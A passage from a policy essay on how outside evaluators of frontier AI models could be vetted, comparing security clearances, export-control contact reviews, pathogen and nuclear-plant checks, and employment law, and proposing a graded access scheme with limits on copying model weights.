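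Evaluators can resolve much of this conflict by publishing their findings and withholding their methods. The public needs to know that a model gave substantial help with a weapon and what the developer did about it, but it doesn't need the prompts. Some findings, though, hint at the method. If an evaluator reports that a safeguard fails against one simple trick, attackers will look for simple tricks. A short delay while the developer repairs the safeguard is easy to defend, but an indefinite delay is not, because other people may find the same trick.

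### Who could check a secret evaluation

The senators' request for an unclassified answer with a classified annex matches Executive Order 13526, under which agencies must, whenever practicable, put classified material in an addendum if it makes up only a small part of a document. An unclassified summary of a model test could give the model's name and version, the dates, the kind of access, the limits the testers set beforehand, whether the model exceeded them, and what the developer then changed, and very little of this information would help an attacker.

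Summaries can mislead if the agency alone writes them. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and a shorter public version. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public version had dropped many of the caveats, which made the judgements sound more certain than they were. Evaluators should therefore approve the summary of their own work and have the right to attach a short dissent.

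Members of Congress can read the full version without a clearance, because holding office gives them access, though their staff need clearances. Members can ask whether an agency ignored a warning, and they control its budget. But few of them could judge the quality of a white-box test, and they can't easily tell voters what they learn. In 2011 Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, but he could not say how. The public learned only through Snowden's leak two years later that the interpretation allowed the bulk collection of phone records.

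Under a 1998 law, intelligence employees and contractors can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing within an agency. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report seems credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Another law forbids agencies to withdraw a clearance in retaliation for a protected report.

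These protections fit AI evaluation badly. They mainly cover reports of unlawful conduct, serious abuses and false statements to Congress, but an evaluator might believe that officials had honestly misjudged a dangerous model. Inspectors general are also less secure in their jobs than they were. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice, but did not reinstate them. A law on AI testing should let evaluators report a serious danger from a model even if nobody has done anything wrong.

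Deadlines help only if missing them has a consequence. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst and one of the five officials who challenged the review system, said that the agency took 11 months to review one of his books. An appeals panel hears challenges from people who think information is wrongly classified, and it has released at least part of the material in most of its cases. But Executive Order 13526 excludes documents awaiting prepublication review from the ordinary procedure for such challenges. An evaluator who disputes the agency's review may therefore have to ask the agency again or sue it, instead of appealing to the panel.

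A better rule would let evaluators publish if officials had not responded within, say, ten working days, and would require officials to explain each deletion. An independent panel with technical knowledge would decide disputes within another ten working days. An overworked official might let a dangerous detail through, but evaluators could reduce that risk by submitting a summary first and the technical report later. They could then publish a warning before the technical report was cleared.

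### JASON

JASON is the best American example of cleared scientists who keep their independence. The group has a few dozen members, mostly professors, and has spent part of each summer since 1960 studying technical problems for the government. Most members hold clearances. The group chooses its new members and can decline a study it considers uninteresting or improper. Some of its reports are public and others remain classified.

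Cleared scientific advisers have contradicted the agencies that paid them. In 2006 the advisory group JASON reviewed how long the plutonium cores of US nuclear weapons would last. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, was then promoting a new warhead, partly because of worries about ageing. JASON concluded that most types of core would last at least 100 years, about twice as long as earlier official estimates. The technical report was classified, but the NNSA released an unclassified summary, and members of Congress who doubted the need for a new warhead used it.

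In 1967, four scientists working with JASON concluded that using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam would bring the United States little advantage and could expose its own forces to nuclear attack. Their report may have helped officials reject the idea, but the public could not read it until 2003. A cleared evaluator of an AI model could likewise do a lot of good by persuading a few officials, while the people affected by the model learned nothing about the findings.

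The government has twice threatened JASON's funding. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted the group to admit three people it had chosen. JASON refused, and DARPA ended its contract. Another Pentagon office took over the contract within the year. In 2019 the Pentagon again moved to end the contract, saying it needed to spend its research money economically, and the NNSA took over. JASON survived because several agencies valued its advice and because Congress noticed.

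A standing group of evaluators could copy parts of JASON's arrangement by choosing its own members, taking money from several agencies and insisting on an unclassified summary of each test. JASON's membership would be harder to copy. Its professors had university salaries during both disputes and could afford to refuse DARPA, whereas an evaluation company that lost its only government client might have to close.

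## Vetting graded by access, without a formal clearance

Citizenship rules, prepublication review and the need for a sponsor all come with access to classified information. An evaluator of an ordinary commercial model sees no classified information, so a developer can check their background without adopting the rest of the clearance system. US law already provides for such checks on people who handle military technology, dangerous pathogens and nuclear reactors.

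AI companies also vet their own staff, each in its own way. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic describes its personnel vetting as strict and that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building other staff cannot enter. An evaluator who tests models at three companies may therefore face three different sets of checks.

### Technology control plans

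A technology control plan is a company's written rules on who may access export-controlled technology and under what safeguards. Defence contractors, chip makers and research universities have used such plans for decades, because showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan isolates the few jobs that involve controlled technology, so that foreign employees can do the other jobs as usual.

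Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argued in Just Security in July 2026 that frontier developers should adopt these plans but change them to log what people ask a model and what it answers. An aircraft manufacturer can log who opens a controlled file, but a model can generate controlled information that no file contains. When an outside evaluator tests a model, the log is also a complete record of the test, so the plan should let only a separate security team read it.

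Khawam and Schnabel match the personnel checks to the harm a person could do.

| Person's access | Check |
|---|---|
| Most employees | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Queries to unreleased models; tests of weapons or cyber abilities | A review of substantive contacts with countries of concern |
| Power to move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, factors from the US clearance guidelines, and continuous vetting |

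The scheme was designed for employees and fits evaluators imperfectly. An evaluator who retrains a test copy to remove its refusals has, in a sense, disabled its safeguards. That is far less dangerous than being able to switch off a public product's filters or copy the weights, and it should not require the same check.

### Contacts as well as nationality

The review of contacts comes from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military technology. It covers foreign organisations that hold unclassified US defence data under a licence or similar approval. According to eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, a British company in that position can share the data with employees from other countries without further approval if they hold a clearance from the British government.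 Otherwise, it must screen them for substantive contacts with restricted countries and have them sign a secrecy agreement.

Substantive contacts include regular travel to a restricted country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, business ties or a home there, and pay from that country. The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to US officials on request.

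Under the rule, nationality alone does not bar anyone, but an employee's substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, create a presumed risk that the technology will be diverted. These employees still need the State Department's express authorisation, according to *Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

A Chinese citizen who phones their parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Read literally, the rule would treat almost every Chinese citizen as a risk, so it is closer to a nationality rule than it first appears. But employers have some room for judgement. DDTC, the State Department office that administers the rules, calls the test a discretionary standard and lets a company that is unsure ask for guidance as a last resort. A sensible reviewer would treat phone calls to a retired parent very differently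 from a monthly payment from a state laboratory.

Employees who are citizens only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland can receive the data without a review of their contacts if they meet a few other conditions.

Khawam and Schnabel borrow the questions in section 126.18, but that section's legal exemption does not cover a US developer's own staff or its visiting evaluators. The developer may therefore need an export licence for a test that could release controlled technology to a Chinese citizen, even if that person does well in the review. Officials can grant the licence on condition that the developer follows its technology control plan. US policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese nationals access to military technology, so the developer would have to keep the person out of any part of the test that involves it.

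### Pathogen laboratories and nuclear plants

In the United States, anyone who works with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus, must first pass a security risk assessment. Congress required these checks after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. The applicant submits a form and fingerprints, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records. The health or agriculture department then approves or refuses access.

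The legal grounds for refusal include a conviction or pending charge for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, unlawful presence in the country, commitment to a mental institution, and a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. Citizens of states that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism are also ineligible unless they are permanent residents. Officials can refuse anyone whom a federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being an agent of a foreign power.

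An assessment generally takes weeks, and approval lasts up to three years. About 230 laboratories were registered in the early 2020s, with thousands of approved staff. Refusals have been rare. A Chinese citizen can pass because China is not on the list of terrorism sponsors.

A search of records can miss a lot. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, had sent the anthrax letters, but he died in 2008 before any trial. He had kept his access to anthrax for years after the attacks despite a history of serious psychiatric problems. Since 2012, the government has also required laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to assess whether staff are suitable and watch for worrying behaviour.

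The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a broader check on anyone who enters a nuclear power plant's protected areas without an escort. The plant's operator verifies the person's identity, recent employment, credit history and references, and obtains a criminal record from the FBI. The person then takes a psychological assessment and drug and alcohol tests before the operator decides whether they are trustworthy and reliable. The operator can refuse access just because the person lied on the form.

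| | Pathogen assessment | Nuclear plant access |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Government | Plant operator |
| Interviews or references | Not for the basic check | Yes |
| Intelligence records | Yes | Not for the operator to see |
| Foreign citizens | Eligible, with the exception for terrorism sponsors | Eligible, after a check of immigration status |
| Repeat checks | At least every three years | Criminal and credit records every five years, or three for the most sensitive jobs |

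The nuclear rules suit the way evaluators work. Plants shut down for refuelling every 18 to 24 months and bring in hundreds of temporary workers, many of whom move from one operator's plant to another's. Screening a new worker usually takes days or weeks, and someone who recently had access at another plant needs fewer new checks. Operators share their records, so other plants can see when a worker has been refused access, but the operator that refused it must explain the decision and let an impartial manager review it.

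In the pathogen assessment, the government searches its own intelligence records for signs that a private worker serves a foreign state, a check that plant operators and AI companies cannot run themselves. The worker needs neither a clearance nor US citizenship. The pathogen and plant regimes both rest on acts of Congress, but no comparable law covers people who test AI models.

### Employment law and missing records

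California, where most frontier developers are based, limits secret background checks through its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a person's character must tell the person the nature and scope of the inquiry, get their written permission and offer them a copy of the report. The report generally cannot include convictions more than seven years old. A company that violates the act can owe the person $10,000 even if the violation did little harm.

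Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A copy of the report could show a foreign agent what investigators had discovered. But the right to a copy protects honest applicants from mistakes. An investigator might confuse an applicant with someone of the same name who works for a Chinese military institute, and the applicant may be the only one who can spot the error.

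Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override such state procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave them in force for other jobs. Gekker and colleagues also want clear legal authority for vetting. They cite a proposal in the fiscal 2026 defence bill as an example of how Congress could set workforce rules for companies with military AI contracts. Such a rule would not cover an evaluator who tests only commercial models.

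**Discrimination law.** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not forbid a preference for US citizens as such. Immigration law does restrict that preference, protecting citizens, refugees and many permanent residents except where a law, regulation or government contract requires employers to distinguish by citizenship. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department said its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

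A review of foreign contacts would flag Chinese Americans with relatives in China far more often than most other applicants, even though it doesn't ban anyone by nationality. Those flagged could argue that the review discriminates by national origin in practice. Title VII makes an exception for jobs under a government security programme based on a statute or executive order. A developer's private scheme would probably not qualify, which is another reason to put the vetting in law. Evaluators who work as independent contractors have weaker protection under Title VII, although an older civil rights law covers discrimination in contracts.

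Other countries' laws create similar problems. Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) explains that the State Department wrote section 126.18 partly because its earlier demands for employees' nationalities and birthplaces conflicted with foreign privacy and labour laws.

According to Gekker and colleagues, ordinary commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, so they omit intelligence records. A developer can ask an evaluator about payments from abroad, but it usually cannot verify a denial. A payment through a foreign relative's account would not appear in a US credit report.

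### The help offered in Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) could supply some of the missing information. It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with threat intelligence, joint security tests and better protection for data centres.

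Khawam and Schnabel expect such help from the government to ease the conflict with California's law. The government would keep any sensitive counterintelligence information and give the developer only a recommendation about access, so the developer would have no secret report to hand over.

This arrangement would be convenient for companies but could be very unfair to evaluators. An agency could advise against someone without giving a reason, and the developer would have little incentive to ignore the advice. The evaluator would probably not be entitled to the hearings available to contractor employees, because the agency had not formally refused a clearance. An evaluator who had embarrassed the government could lose access without learning why.

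The memorandum also leaves open whether the help extends to people who don't work for a developer. An evaluation company might qualify as a willing partner, but a university or nonprofit fits the phrase "private-sector companies" less easily. Under a separate provision, officials are to start work on a reserve of AI experts from outside government. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes it as a vetted pool that the government could call on. The pool could include evaluators, though its purpose is to support federal work, not to test models for developers.

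There is little public sign that the vetting help has begun. The NSA centre responsible for the partnerships has been renamed, and NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes work with industry and experts but does not mention background checks. The agency's 8 December statement on foreign spying, reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), does not mention vetting either. The agency may be helping privately, but evaluators cannot apply for vetting until the rules are published.

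The government may also prefer stricter measures. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models before companies objected. By December the NSA, which is supposed to help with lighter vetting, was considering full clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. Geo News notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and that requiring them would force companies to seek exemptions for foreign experts or limit the research to US staff.

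Another agency might take on the job. Nevo suggested the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but Horizon reported in June 2026 that it had lost about a third of its staff within a year.

### A graded scheme for outside evaluators

The table adapts these regimes to people who test models from outside. Each row includes the checks and duties of the rows above it, except the last, which replaces them with the government's own rules.

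| Access held | Checks required | Place of work | Duties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a product with its normal safeguards | Identity; government lists of restricted people | The evaluator's own office | Keep methods of attack private until an agreed date |
| Queries to an unreleased model or one without refusals; filters' responses; retraining through an interface | Employment, references, funding and foreign contacts | The evaluator's own office, over a logged connection | Destroy dangerous answers; report suspicious approaches for a year |
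| Programs run on the model's internals, with limited output | An interview; criminal and financial records, where the law allows | A locked room linked to a sealed area in the developer's data centre | Return notes on the model's design; report suspicious approaches for two years |
| A copy of the weights, or the power to export them | A full questionnaire, interviews with referees and a government search of intelligence records, with regular rechecks | An isolated site, with two people present | Confirm the destruction of every copy; report job offers from abroad for two years |
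| Classified information or Restricted Data | A formal clearance | An accredited room | The government's secrecy rules |

Checks increase most when a person is able to take the weights away. Someone who runs programs on the internals may study the model more closely than an engineer who moves files between servers, but the engineer could do far more damage by stealing the weights. The scheme therefore does not treat "white-box access" as a single category.

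The duties for unclassified work don't prevent evaluators from testing a competitor's model or publishing their conclusions. Evaluators have to report approaches for only a year or two, because most of what they learn about one model is soon outdated. Any agreed delay before publication should also be short, since a developer could use a long one to suppress a finding.

An independent body should run the checks for all developers. A check for one test could then count for the next, much as nuclear operators share results between plants. The body would tell a developer only which row the person had qualified for and any conditions. It would need to publish its grounds for refusal and meet a deadline of perhaps ten working days for the first two rows.

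If the body refuses an evaluator, it should give its reasons and allow an appeal. If a government recommendation was based on secret information, one member of the appeal panel, the only person who would need a clearance, could read the evidence and check whether it concerns the evaluator's conduct or only their nationality.

### The example team under graded vetting

Suppose this independent body exists and receives the four evaluators' forms on 7 December 2026, four weeks before the test. The US engineer will ask the model about biological weapons, the postdoctoral researcher will retrain it, the British academic will attack its safeguards, and the Chinese citizen will study its internal signals.

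| Team member | Row of the scheme | Likely result by 4 January 2027 | With a full clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US engineer | Second | Approved | Possibly ready, if the old clearance lapsed recently |
| US postdoctoral researcher | Second | Approved | July to September 2027, on average |
| British academic | Second | Approved | Ineligible, apart from rare exceptions |
| Chinese citizen | Third | Uncertain | Ineligible |

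The Chinese citizen needs the deepest access and has the most foreign contacts, so this is the hardest decision. The reviewer should ask about money from Chinese state bodies, duties to a Chinese employer, and whether officials have contacted the evaluator or their family. If the answers raise no specific concern, the reviewer could approve the narrow task of running a probe on harmless text. The developer's lawyers would still have to confirm that the task needed no export licence.

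If each evaluator again has an independent 20% chance of finding a particular fault, refusing the Chinese citizen would cut the team's chance from 59% to 49%, still far above the 20% chance of the engineer working alone. The real loss could be larger than ten percentage points, because the remaining three would lack the specialist in internal signals.

A full clearance would still check the two Americans more thoroughly. But under the graded scheme, the test would begin with three or four people instead of one, and nobody on the team would take on a lifelong duty to submit their writing to the government.

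### A trained agent with a clean record

An intelligence service would prepare its agent for these questions. The agent would have no debts or suspicious travel, and would deny any contact with the service. Real colleagues would give sincere references because they would not know about the spying. A private reviewer would very probably approve such a person. Full vetting might catch some agents, but it passed the Cuban spy Ana Montes.

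The scheme relies on copying limits to stop this agent from taking the weights. Under RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour on output from the sealed area, an agent who exported the maximum around the clock for four weeks could take about 269 megabytes, or roughly 0.013% of a two-terabyte set of weights. Exporting the full set would take about 570 years.

Limiting how much data can leave protects only large files. As plain text, 269 megabytes could hold about 45 million words, more than enough for a developer's internal papers on how it trains models. Those papers should stay out of the sealed area, and the exit channel should accept only results in an agreed format, such as a score for each token. The agent could still remember a successful attack on the safeguards, so the developer should repair the safeguards quickly.

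Government help with intelligence records would be most valuable for vetting the developer's own administrators, who can change the limits on copying. An evaluator could run any of the four example tests without that power or a copy of the weights.
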